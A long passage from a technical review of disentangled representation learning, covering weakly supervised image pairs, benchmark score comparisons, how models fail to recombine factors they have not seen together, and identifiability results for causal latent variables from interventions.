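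Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 trained on single images. On five datasets, including photographs of a real robot arm, Ada-GVAE had clearly higher DCI scores than the single-image models. It worked best when few factors changed within each pair. An older method that needs a label for the changed factor did worse when several factors had changed but only one was labeled.

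Pairs also eased the selection problem from the 2019 study. Models that reconstructed the pairs well tended to have codes that let classifiers predict the factors accurately, so researchers could choose a model without labels. Such codes also helped a network learn an abstract reasoning task, but only when it had few training examples.

Träuble and colleagues then used pairs with correlated factors, which the theorem does not cover. The two images in a pair differed in one factor but still followed the correlation, so a large object never appeared at an angle that was very unlikely for its size. The models still often achieved a perfect DCI score. This is strong evidence that training on small, isolated changes can separate factors that training on single images leaves mixed.

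But in these experiments the researchers knew the true factors and used them to construct the pairs. In ordinary video, lighting, background and several objects may all change from one frame to the next. Locatello and colleagues left tests on real data with unobserved factors for future work.

### Higher scores since 2023

Newer methods for single images rely on different biases. Hsu and colleagues use latent quantization, which limits each latent variable to its own set of ten learned values. The decoder must reuse these values across many images, which encourages it to give each value a consistent meaning. They also apply unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that favours simpler functions. Their model, QLAE, reached an InfoM of 0.95 on Shapes3D, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE. On photographs of the MPI3D robot, QLAE scored 0.61 and β-VAE scored 0.45.

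Hsu and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why QLAE works so well. They worry that its bias may suit the benchmarks too closely, because the factors in those datasets are discrete and the images have almost no noise. *Tripod* (2024) combined three biases and raised average DCI over the same four benchmarks to 0.64, from 0.59 for QLAE in the original experiments.

*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) replaces each single-number variable with a long vector. The model combines each value vector with a fixed label vector and adds the results. The decoder can use the labels to approximately recover the values.

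*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses vectors. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise towards an image. The method divides this velocity among 20 factor vectors and penalises overlap between the parts, which resembles the orthogonality condition of independent mechanism analysis. But how the vectors enter the network mattered more than the penalty. On rendered robot images, removing the penalty lowered DCI from 0.71 to 0.64, while replacing the attention layers that connect the vectors to the image lowered it to 0.44.

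The DCI scores show both the progress and the difficulty of comparing papers:

| Method | Experiments by | Shapes3D | Robot images |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Hsu and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.31 (photographs) |
| QLAE | Hsu and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.36 (photographs) |
| β-VAE | Velasquez Olivera and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.29 (photographs) |
| QLAE | Velasquez Olivera and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.51 (photographs) |
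| Holographic vectors | Velasquez Olivera and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.55 (photographs) |
| FactorVAE | Chi and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.24 (rendered) |
| Flow matching | Chi and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.71 (rendered) |

Within each set of experiments, the newer methods clearly beat the older ones. But QLAE's score on the robot photographs differs by 0.15 between two papers, so small differences across papers mean little. The ranking can also depend on the metric. On those photographs, the holographic method beat QLAE on DCI but scored lower on InfoM (0.51 against 0.56). For flow matching, Chi and colleagues compress high-dimensional codes with PCA before scoring them, so a score of 0.98 does not mean that each factor has a single number in the original code.

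Some tests now use realistic data, but they still provide only a small part of the evidence. The robot photographs are real, but the robot's operators controlled the factors and varied them independently. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and trains a model so that mixing parts of different codes still produces valid images. Correlating up to three pairs of factors in Shapes3D lowered the model's DCI score only from 0.84 to about 0.80. This result is encouraging, but the images are still rendered and their factors are known.

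Chi and colleagues also tested their model on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as glasses. It scored 0.913 on a measure of how well individual coordinates match the attributes, slightly above the 0.905 of the best earlier method they tested. The measure uses the gap between the two most predictive coordinates for each attribute, so, as with MIG, a coordinate that mixes two attributes can still score well.

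*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) goes further towards practical use. It trains Ada-GVAE on pairs of artificial textured shapes and transfers the model to real microscope images, whose factors are unknown or only partly known. The transferred model achieved good disentanglement scores, and classification was significantly more accurate when its input was features from a pretrained network instead of raw images. The paper reports no known earlier application of disentangled representation learning to real-world datasets.

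## Whether separated factors help a model handle unseen cases

A disentanglement score measures how well a model's codes separate factors in images like those in its training data. Researchers hoped that disentangled codes would also help with unfamiliar images. If one variable tracks shape and another tracks position, combining the value for "square" with the value for "far right" should give a square on the far right, even if the training data contain none.

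Montero and colleagues tested this in a 2021 study. They trained standard VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D, and obtained codes that ranged from badly entangled to fairly well disentangled. They then tested each model on reconstructing images of a kind missing from its training data. In the easiest test, the training data lacked only one combination of all the factors. In the second, it lacked a range of combinations, such as squares in the right half or oblong objects in half of the colours. In the third, it lacked every shape in the right half.

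Every model passed the easiest test and failed the other two, whatever its disentanglement score, and deeper decoders did no better. The more disentangled models substituted a familiar shape, while entangled ones tended to draw a shapeless blob in the right place, which keeps the pixel error low. The decoder that received the true factor values also failed, although its error was lower than the other models', so a model can have a low average error and still fail to recombine factors.

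Montero and colleagues ran three random seeds for each setting and reported the most disentangled run. Selecting runs this way favours the idea that disentanglement helps, so their negative result is more convincing. They concluded that all the models generalise by similarity to training images.

Perhaps reconstruction simply gives a decoder too little reason to learn how factors combine. To check, they designed a composition task. The model receives two images and an instruction, such as "shape", and must redraw the first image with the shape from the second. It learned the task and, without any extra penalty, highly disentangled codes. The harder tests still defeated it:

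| Missing from training | Disentanglement (1 is best) | Error on training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| All values beyond a limit | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

### Encoders misplace unseen combinations

A model can reconstruct an image badly because its encoder gives the image the wrong code, because its decoder draws the wrong image from the right code, or both. The test of a decoder given the true factor values had already shown that decoders can fail on their own. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) then examined the encoders.

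They reused the composition task because it produces such well-organised codes. The model encodes the two images as z₁ and z₂ and mixes them one variable at a time:

z_out = (1 − c) z₁ + c z₂

The number c sets how much of each variable comes from the second image. After training, one variable tracked shape and another tracked position, so it was clear where in the latent space a square on the right belonged. The encoder instead shifted the codes for these squares towards those of familiar images. The same happened with missing colours of an oblong object in Shapes3D and, less severely, with missing heights of a cylinder in the robot dataset MPI3D. Models usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong.

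Two further experiments ruled out the decoder as the sole cause. In one, Montero and colleagues trained encoders to predict the true factor values, with no decoder, and the encoders still misplaced the missing combinations. In the other, they trained a full model on all the images, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder without the missing combinations. The decoder could draw the missing images from the right codes, but the encoder didn't produce those codes.

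Models did succeed on some recombinations, such as correctly encoding and drawing rooms with warm-coloured floors and cold-coloured walls when the training data had none. Floor and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each from its own part of the image. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, and Montero and colleagues call such factors interactive. CascadeVAE, a model with discrete latent variables, also failed on the missing squares, which suggests that shape isn't hard simply because it has no intermediate values.

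This distinction helps explain some earlier reports of success. For instance, a model called SCAN generated an image of a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling, a combination absent from its training data. These colours fill separate parts of the picture. According to the 2021 study, it is also unclear how many similar rooms the training data contained.

The distinction doesn't cover every case. A circle's horizontal and vertical positions also determine the same pixels, yet a model with a Spatial Broadcast Decoder correctly placed circles in the middle of the image, even though its training images had none there. This decoder receives the coordinates of every pixel along with the code. When Montero and colleagues added a choice between triangles and squares, the model failed too.

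### Predicting factors outside the training range

Schott and colleagues looked beyond VAEs and tested more than 2,000 trained models from 17 approaches. Some learned disentangled codes from single images or pairs of images. Others were ordinary image networks trained with labels to predict the factors, a few after pretraining on ImageNet. The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, photographs from MPI3D, and CelebGlow, which contains artificial faces that vary in properties such as age and smile.

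They divided each dataset in four ways. A random division provided a baseline, and the other three tested recombination, interpolation and extrapolation beyond the range. Training always used about 30% of the images. The models had to predict the factor values, and the score for each factor was

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

A model that always predicts the average scores 0. Scores were much lower on the other three divisions than on the random one, and the drop was largest for the robot photographs. Shapes3D was again a partial exception, with fairly good scores on recombination and interpolation. Its floor, walls and object always occupy the same places, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot, whereas in the robot photographs it first has to find the object.

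Beyond the training range, predictions moved back towards familiar values. Schott and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

If the training positions average 0.25 and a model predicts 0.45 for a shape that is really at 0.8, r is 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. Most ratios were below 1. Different networks also made similar mistakes. On every dataset except CelebGlow, their predictions for out-of-range values correlated with each other at 0.57 or higher and correlated negatively with the truth.

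When only one factor was outside its range, predictions of the other factors stayed close to normal on average, though they varied more. For example, a network could misjudge the size of an unusually large heart and still locate it.

Disentanglement correlated with performance on these tests (Pearson's r = 0.63). But the disentanglement methods did worse overall than networks trained directly on labels, so the correlation is no reason to prefer them. The correlation is also less informative than it looks, because Schott and colleagues computed the disentanglement score from the codes of training and test images together. An encoder that works well on test images will therefore tend to have both a higher score and better predictions.

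### Reading factors and rendering them

Given ideal codes, Schott and colleagues' network predicted the factors of unseen cases almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99), while Montero and colleagues' decoder failed to draw the missing squares. These results seem to conflict, but the first network used its codes to predict factors and the second used them to draw images.

Reading position from a disentangled code is trivial because one of the numbers already is the position, perhaps with its sign reversed. The network only has to output that number and ignore the rest. Since its output doesn't depend on shape, a new pairing of shape and position won't disrupt it.

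Rendering requires the factors to interact. Consider the pixel where the corner of a square at position 0.8 should be, a corner that an ellipse in the same place would not reach:

| Shape | Position | Pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 0.3 | Black |
| Ellipse | 0.8 | Black |
| Square | 0.3 | Black |
| Square | 0.8 | White |

The training data contain only the first three rows. In those rows, neither changing the shape nor changing the position affects the pixel, so a decoder that adds the separate effects of the two factors will leave the pixel black. To make it white, the decoder must have learned that a square keeps its form when it moves, and a disentangled code doesn't contain that rule.

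The near-perfect reading also depended on Schott and colleagues supplying ideal codes for the test images. In practice an encoder has to produce the codes from pixels, and the 2022 experiments show that it often gets them wrong for unseen combinations. Reading the factors from a good code is therefore easy, but models fail when they have to encode an unfamiliar image well or generate one from a good code.

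### How a decoder mixes factors it received separately

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies the rendering failure in about the simplest setting possible. A network receives two coordinates, x and y, and must draw one blurred spot at that point in an N by N pixel image. The training data include every value of x and every value of y, but no pairs that fall inside a square in the middle of the image.

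Separate neurons carry x and y, so the input is disentangled by construction. Liang and colleagues represented the coordinates in several ways, including a row of neurons whose activity peaks at the right place and a single neuron whose activity rises with the coordinate. Some versions drew correct spots a little way into the empty square, but further in, all of them drew several spots at once. An encoder can't have caused these errors, because the model has none.

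The extra spots lined up with the requested x or the requested y. The network was combining training images that shared one coordinate with the request. For a decoder D and an unseen pair (x, y), the output was close to

D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the inputs averaged over all the training positions. This is the additive mistake from the pixel example. The network draws the union of "this x" and "this y", but a correct spot lies where they intersect.

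To find where the separation breaks down, Liang and colleagues examined each layer. They used the matrix g = JᵀJ, where J records how the layer's activations respond to small changes in x and y, and calculated

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

The score is 1 when the two coordinates change the activations in perpendicular directions. A decoder that drew round spots correctly would score 1 at its output, because moving a round spot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions. In the trained networks, the score fell from layer to layer, and the representation became most distorted around the empty square. Factors that are disentangled at one layer can therefore become entangled again in later layers.

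They found two remedies. One changes the architecture to give each value of x and each value of y its own N-by-N grid of learned numbers, laid out like the image. Training penalties keep the grids simple by limiting the number of patterns that make up each one and discouraging isolated large entries. With these penalties, the grids became stripes. The grid for x = 14, for example, became a stripe at that coordinate, and later layers could find where two stripes cross. The architecture had the best results on unseen positions when trained with both penalties, and it still did well on familiar ones. Without them, it had the lowest error on training positions but the highest on unseen ones.

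The other remedy changes the data. Liang and colleagues added pictures of single factors, with a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y, making 2N pictures in all. A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign at unseen positions, which is the union again but centred in the right place. When some ordinary spots from outside the empty region were added, the network learned to draw a proper spot inside that region too.

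Training with stripes required much less data. When the network trained on spots alone, the number of images it needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³, so doubling the image's width required eight times as many. With stripes, the total grew in proportion to N, even when it included enough spots for the network to draw spots rather than plus signs.

Both remedies show the network what a factor looks like in the image, which a disentangled code does not do. Coordinates suit this approach because a stripe can show an x value without specifying y, whereas no picture can show squareness without giving the square a position. Liang and colleagues don't claim their remedies will work everywhere, and they leave tests on standard datasets for later.

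### Where separation does help

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) report the large study most favourable to disentanglement in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. They rendered a million images of a robot finger with three joints next to a coloured cube, and took about 1,800 photographs of the real equipment. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on the rendered images, using either single images or pairs that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs gave highly disentangled codes, and 29% of the models trained this way had a DCI score above 0.99.

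They then trained small networks to predict the factors from the codes and tested them on new cube colours and on the photographs. These prediction networks had never been trained on the new colours, while the encoder had been trained on them in some tests but not in others. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that disentanglement predicts performance in such tests well, although Schott and colleagues describe the relation as slight when the images are also new to the encoder.

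The result is limited because the score left out the factor that had changed. When the cube had a new colour, the networks had to predict its position and rotation and the angles of the joints, but not its colour. A disentangled code should help with this, since colour has its own variable and a network that predicts position can ignore it. So the study gives good evidence that separation helps a model predict familiar factors when another factor has an unfamiliar value, but it doesn't show that the model can predict the unfamiliar value.

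There was also weak evidence that models could render unseen cases. When Dittadi and colleagues varied one latent variable at a time, highly disentangled models drew the fingertip passing through the cube or the floor, which never happens in the data. However, this evidence comes only from looking at examples, and the models may have interpolated, since the impossible positions lie between possible ones.

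Labels allow a stricter kind of separation. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image networks to name every factor in an image. They ranked their tests by the smallest number of factor values that any test image shared with its closest match in the training data. When that number was at least two, most networks were nearly perfect on dSprites and Shapes3D. Accuracy fell sharply when it was one, and no network generalised properly when test images had values absent from training.

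Using a separate network for each factor helped with recombination, but it multiplied the number of weights. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore also tried separating only the first layer and the final classifier. The table shows how often each design got all the factors right on unseen combinations:

| Dataset | One shared network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
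| MPI3D | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle shapes) | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 44% | 47% |
| CLEVR (rendered objects) | 25% | 54% | 54% |
| Extra weights | – | 6–16% | 300–600% |

These large gains come from keeping the factors separate throughout the computation, whereas a disentangled code separates them at only one point. However, the method needs a label for every factor, and it analyzes images but does not generate them.

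### Separating objects as well as factors

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) describes a parallel line of research on object-centric models, which give each object in a scene its own part of the code. The aim is for the model to treat objects as building blocks. One such model, Slot Attention, has several groups of latent variables called slots, which compete to account for parts of the image. A decoder draws the contents of each slot separately.

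Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, tested whether object-centric models can also handle new combinations of a single object's properties. They left images of the oblong object in half of its colours out of the Shapes3D training data. Slot Attention, an object-centric model, reconstructed the missing combinations with an error of 10, while an ordinary autoencoder's error was 180. Mistakes are hard to see when the error is below about 20.

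With half of the heart's rotations removed from dSprites, the model still drew the heart badly, although it appeared to identify the shape and angle. The researchers suspected that small details were the problem, since the notch of a heart at a new angle is a pattern of pixels that occurs nowhere in training. To test this, they built a dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five squares whose outlines contain only straight lines and right angles. A simplified model with one slot could draw familiar pentominoes at missing rotations, as well as pentominoes that were missing entirely. Its error was 2.5 with one new shape, 2.6 with three and 6.4 with six.

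These are successes on tests that earlier models failed, although most of the experiments used a single random seed. They are weaker evidence for separated factors. A classifier trained on the one-slot model's codes recognised 98% of shapes in familiar combinations but only 50% in the missing ones, even though the model drew the missing ones well. A code that can describe a completely new shape probably records the arrangement of lines and corners and has no variable for "which shape". Good rendering therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier can identify shapes from the codes, or vice versa.

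Montero and colleagues suggested in 2021 that disentangled factors might be necessary but not sufficient, and that a model also needs a way to bind them together while keeping them independent. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, built such a mechanism into an attention layer. It multiplies a vector for each property, such as colour, by a vector for its value, such as red. On a version of the composition task, the layer had lower errors on missing combinations than ordinary attention, including when factors interacted. But the researchers supplied the latent values by hand and the layer's output was another code, so the experiment skipped both steps at which image models fail.

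### Whether scale removes the problem

All these models are small by current standards, so larger networks and datasets might solve the problem without any special structure. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data separately from the number of concepts and combinations in it. Models recombined concepts better when the data was more varied, but more data of the same kind was not enough. Two families of large pretrained image encoders, CLIP and DINO, recognised unseen combinations better than chance but imperfectly. Pretraining also didn't solve the problem for the networks that Camposampiero and colleagues tested, and those pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than networks trained from scratch.

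A follow-up looked inside such encoders. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked how closely an image's code matches a sum with one vector for each concept:

z ≈ u_shape + u_colour + u_position + …

With six concepts of ten values each, 60 such vectors would describe a million combinations. In the CLIP, DINO and SigLIP model families, these sums explained between 40% and 60% of the relevant variation, more than in an untrained network. The vectors for different concepts were also nearly perpendicular.

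Uselis and colleagues measured recombination by training linear classifiers on 10% of all combinations and testing them on others. Accuracy was higher for encoders whose codes were closer to a sum, on all three datasets in the main comparison. This correlation across existing models can't show that additive structure causes the higher accuracy, but they also prove that ideal recombination with linear classifiers requires additive structure under certain conditions.

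A code can have the additive structure without being disentangled in the sense of having one variable per factor. If we rotate the whole code, it remains a sum of perpendicular parts and linear classifiers work just as well, but each coordinate may now mix several concepts. Large encoders can therefore get better at recognizing new combinations of concepts without their individual latent variables becoming easier to interpret.

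For rendering, the most direct evidence comes from Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes and gave each model the exact factor values as input, much as Montero and colleagues did with their decoder. The table shows average accuracy:

| Factor | Training range | New values inside the range | Values outside the range |
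|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 5 to 20 pixels | 97% | 52% |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre in each direction | 97% | 30% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100% | 68% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | – | 53% |

The models could extrapolate a little. They drew circles correctly up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27 pixels up. For positions well outside the training range, they sometimes drew several circles, similar to what Liang and colleagues saw. Results for rotation depended heavily on the random seed. Four of ten runs handled every missing angle, and three failed badly near 0°. Rotation is also an easier case, because angles wrap around and no missing angle was more than 45° from one in the training data.

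Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to extrapolation. A larger network had higher average accuracy on position and number but lower accuracy on radius and rotation. The way the values entered the network mattered more. With a plain linear input, accuracy on unseen radii was 52%, compared with 10% or less with two standard ways of encoding numbers. Sethi and colleagues found that, for recombination, many combinations with few examples each worked better than few combinations with many examples, as Uselis and colleagues had found for recognition.

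They also prompted eight pretrained text-to-image models for the same four factors. None produced objects of the requested size, and the best drew the right number 58% of the time. These models lack precise control, but too little is known about their training data to tell which requests were new. A model may have failed on something common in its training data or succeeded by copying an example from it.

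*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for pretrained diffusion models. Its method searches for peaks in the density a model has learned at each noise level, converts them into simple Gaussian components, and multiplies these together to steer generation towards an unseen combination of factors. The results suggest that a trained model can contain reusable parts, which a suitable procedure can combine. The tests cover new combinations of known factors, so they do not show whether the method would help with values outside the training range.

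## How interventions can pin down causal latent variables

A flexible model trained on a single distribution can fit it perfectly with many different latent codes. Causal representation learning narrows the choice by using several datasets, called environments, from the same process under different conditions. They might be weather records from two countries, or measurements of cells with and without a drug. Unlike the image pairs that Ada-GVAE uses, environments don't have to show the same scene or cell before and after a change.

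### Variables that can change separately

In the programme that Schölkopf and colleagues set out in 2021, the latent variables S₁, …, Sₙ form a structural causal model. Their joint distribution is a product of mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes:

P(S₁, …, Sₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Sᵢ | PAᵢ)

The example of Austrian and Swiss weather stations relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the mechanisms do not influence each other and that knowing one gives no information about the others. For instance, knowing the distribution of altitudes in a country does not reveal how altitude cools the air.

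Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. If we write the joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T as P(A)P(T|A), only P(A) differs much between two countries. If we write it as P(T)P(A|T), both parts generally differ. The number of parts that change is therefore evidence about which description is causal. The hypothesis can fail, though, because a drug may disturb many processes in a cell at once.

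Independent mechanisms do not imply independent variables. Latent variables with independent mechanisms are statistically independent only in the special case where none of them causes another. When some do, a method that requires independence may settle for different variables, as VAEs did when size and angle were correlated. Suppose that altitude A and temperature T, in suitable units, satisfy

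T := −A + R

where R is independent noise, meaning how much warmer a place is than its altitude predicts. A and T are correlated, while A and R are independent and contain the same information. A search for independent variables would therefore favour R over T. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, call a code like (A, R) a "spurious ICA solution".

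### What a second environment rules out

The benefit of a second environment is easiest to see with a linear decoder and no causal relations. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian latent variables with variance 1. In one environment, any rotation of them fits the data equally well. Now suppose that z₁ has variance 4 in a second environment and nothing else changes. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

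a = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a | 1 | 2.5 |
| Variance of b | 1 | 2.5 |
| Covariance of a and b | 0 | 1.5 |

Requiring the latent variables to be independent in both environments rules out a and b. A rotation by any angle θ gives a covariance of 1.5 sin 2θ in the second environment, which is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Those rotations only swap the variables or flip their signs. The scale of each variable also remains undetermined, because the decoder can undo any change of units.

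The variances have to change by different factors. If both variables had variance 4 in the second environment, every rotation would still fit. Likewise, if a third latent variable's variance stayed at 1, we could still rotate it together with z₂.

A change in the mean is less informative. Suppose the second environment raises the mean of z₁ by 3 and leaves its variance at 1. Then a and b both have a mean of 2.1 there but remain independent, so requiring independence cannot rule them out.

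### Auxiliary variables and nonlinear decoders

With a nonlinear decoder, comparing covariances is no longer enough, but we can compare densities instead. If there is no observation noise, the volume term in the change-of-variables formula depends only on the decoder, so it cancels when we compare two environments. In the example where the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4,

log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = 0.375 z₁² − 0.69

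We can estimate the left side from the data without knowing the decoder, and it gives the size of z₁ for each observation, however complicated the decoder is. To find z₂ in the same way, we need a third environment in which the variance of z₂ changes.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, develop this idea into the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Its prior depends on an observed auxiliary variable u, such as the time, the environment or a class label. Their main theorem has three central conditions:

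- For each value of u, the n latent variables are independent. Each follows an exponential-family distribution, a class that includes Gaussians, with k features that can vary with u. For a Gaussian, k is 1 if only the variance varies and 2 if the mean varies too.
- The decoder never gives two codes the same output, apart from independent observation noise.
- There are at least nk + 1 values of u, and the distributions change between them in sufficiently different ways.

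With five Gaussian latent variables whose means and variances both change, researchers need at least 11 values of u. Under further smoothness conditions, any two models that fit the data perfectly then have the same latent variables, except that the variables may be in a different order and each may be transformed separately. In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 values of u, iVAE's variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover them.

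Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails for Gaussian variables if only their means change, as in the example above. They had also claimed that the guarantee holds for discrete observations, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis provides a way to use changes in the mean. When only the mean of z₁ rises, one variable changes in the original code and two change in the rotated code, so a preference for fewer changes favours the original. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) proves theorems based on this preference for cases where an observed action affects only a few latent variables, or where each variable depends on only a few past values. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies the idea to cells with a VAE that learns a mask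 selecting which latent variables each intervention shifts. Sparsity allows recovery under weaker assumptions than iVAE requires.

But iVAE's theorem still requires the latent variables to be independent within each environment. Altitude and temperature are correlated within every country, so the theorem can apply to A and R but not to A and T.

### Interventions on variables that cause one another

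Suppose two instruments each record a mixture of altitude and temperature:

x₁ = 2A − 2T and x₂ = 2T − A

We can describe the same readings with A and R:

x₁ = 4A − 2R and x₂ = 2R − 3A

If we add data from a flatter country, where altitude has a quarter of the variance, only the distribution of A changes under both descriptions, and both predict exactly the same readings. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, use these numbers, with unnamed variables, to show that intervening on the cause alone may not reveal whether a causal relation exists.

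An intervention on temperature settles which variables are causal. If heaters and coolers set the temperature T at random, regardless of altitude A, then A and T become independent, while A and R are correlated because R = T + A. If A and R were the causal variables, with no causal relation between them, intervening on one of them could not make them correlated.

The theorems use do-interventions, which set a variable to a constant, and two kinds of intervention that let the variable vary. A perfect intervention removes the influence of the variable's causes, as the heaters and coolers do. A soft intervention, in the narrower sense used here, changes the variable's mechanism without removing that influence.

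Squires and colleagues proved that, when both the decoder and the causal model are linear, one perfect intervention on each latent variable plus data collected without interventions is enough to identify the latent variables. In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough.

Later theorems allow nonlinear decoders. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, cover polynomial decoders. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, allow any smooth invertible decoder but keep a linear Gaussian causal model. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, and Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, assume no particular form for the decoder or the causal model. Moran and Aragam also describe a 2023 theorem by Zhang and colleagues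 about soft interventions. They call its causal model linear, but Varici and colleagues list it as nonlinear.

| Theorem | Decoder | Causal model | Interventions on each variable | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect | Variables and graph |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft | Ancestors |
| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | One perfect | Variables and graph |
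| Varici and colleagues | Linear | Any | One soft | Ancestors |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Any | One do-intervention | Variables |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial | Accounts differ | One soft | Ancestors, or the full graph if it is sparse enough |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Linear Gaussian | One perfect | Variables and graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Linear Gaussian | One soft | Ancestors |
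| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Any, with two variables | One perfect | Variables and graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Any | Two perfect, in known pairs | Variables and graph |
| Varici and colleagues | Smooth, invertible | Any | Two perfect, pairs unknown | Variables and graph |

"Variables" in the last column means that the latent variables are identified up to their order and, depending on the theorem, either a change of units or a separate transformation of each. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, in their setting, more interventions of this kind could not remove the remaining ambiguity, because a transformed variable has a correspondingly transformed mechanism and intervening on it produces the same data.

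"Ancestors" is a much weaker result, meaning that the data show which variables are upstream of which others, but not which influences are direct. For example, if altitude affects temperature and temperature affects crop yields, the data would show that altitude is upstream of yields, but not whether it also affects them directly, as well as through temperature.

Some soft interventions reveal even less. Buchholz and colleagues show that any causal graph is compatible with the data if every intervention on a variable that has causes changes only that variable's noise. In the weather example, changing the variance of R intervenes on temperature in this way, and the code (A, R) still explains all the data with two independent variables. However, Varici and colleagues recover the full graph from soft interventions when the decoder is linear and the causal model is sufficiently nonlinear.

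### How sparse differences reveal the variables

Varici and colleagues base their proofs on the score, the gradient of the log-density, which measures how the log-density responds to a small change in each variable. An intervention replaces one factor in the product of mechanisms, so subtracting the log-densities of two environments cancels all the other factors. With two perfect interventions on the same variable, the result depends only on that variable, so the difference between the two scores has only one nonzero entry. If one of the environments has no intervention, the difference also depends on the variable's direct causes, which helps explain why the most general theorems use two interventions per variable.

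Suppose the heaters and coolers set temperatures with variance 1, around a mean of 0 in one environment and 1 in another. The difference in log-density is then T − ½. With the code (A, T), the difference between the scores is (0, 1), because the log-density difference depends only on T. With the code (A, R), T is R − A, so the difference between the scores is (−1, 1), which is less sparse than with the correct code, (A, T).

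One pair of environments is not enough to identify the correct code, since the incorrect code (A + T, T) also gives (0, 1). A similar pair of interventions on altitude distinguishes the two. The difference in log-density is then A − ½, which gives (1, 0) with the correct code but (1, −1) with the incorrect one.

Nobody observes the latent scores directly, but researchers can estimate the scores of the data and convert them with the decoder's Jacobian J. The method considers only encoders and decoders that together reconstruct the data perfectly, and among these it minimises

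Σ ‖Jᵀ(s − s′)‖₀

Here s and s′ are the data scores in a pair of environments with interventions on the same variable, ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, and the sum runs over the pairs. Varici and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the latent variables. They also extend the method to cases where the pairing of environments is unknown.

Do-interventions allow an even simpler argument. Ahuja and colleagues first show that if the true and learned decoders are polynomials of the same degree, the learned code can differ from the true one only by a linear map and a shift. Suppose there is one latent variable z and the decoders have degree two. Both the learned variable and its square must then be polynomials in z of degree at most two. If the learned variable contained z², its square would contain z⁴, so the learned variable can only be a multiple of z plus a constant.

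Ahuja and colleagues next use a dataset in which z₁ is constant and the other latent variables vary freely, and require one learned variable to be constant there too. That learned variable is a weighted sum of the true latent variables plus a constant, so it can stay constant only if every freely varying variable has zero weight. It must therefore be z₁, up to scale and shift. For decoders that are not polynomials, they need many do-interventions on each variable and get only an approximate guarantee.

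### How realistic the assumptions are

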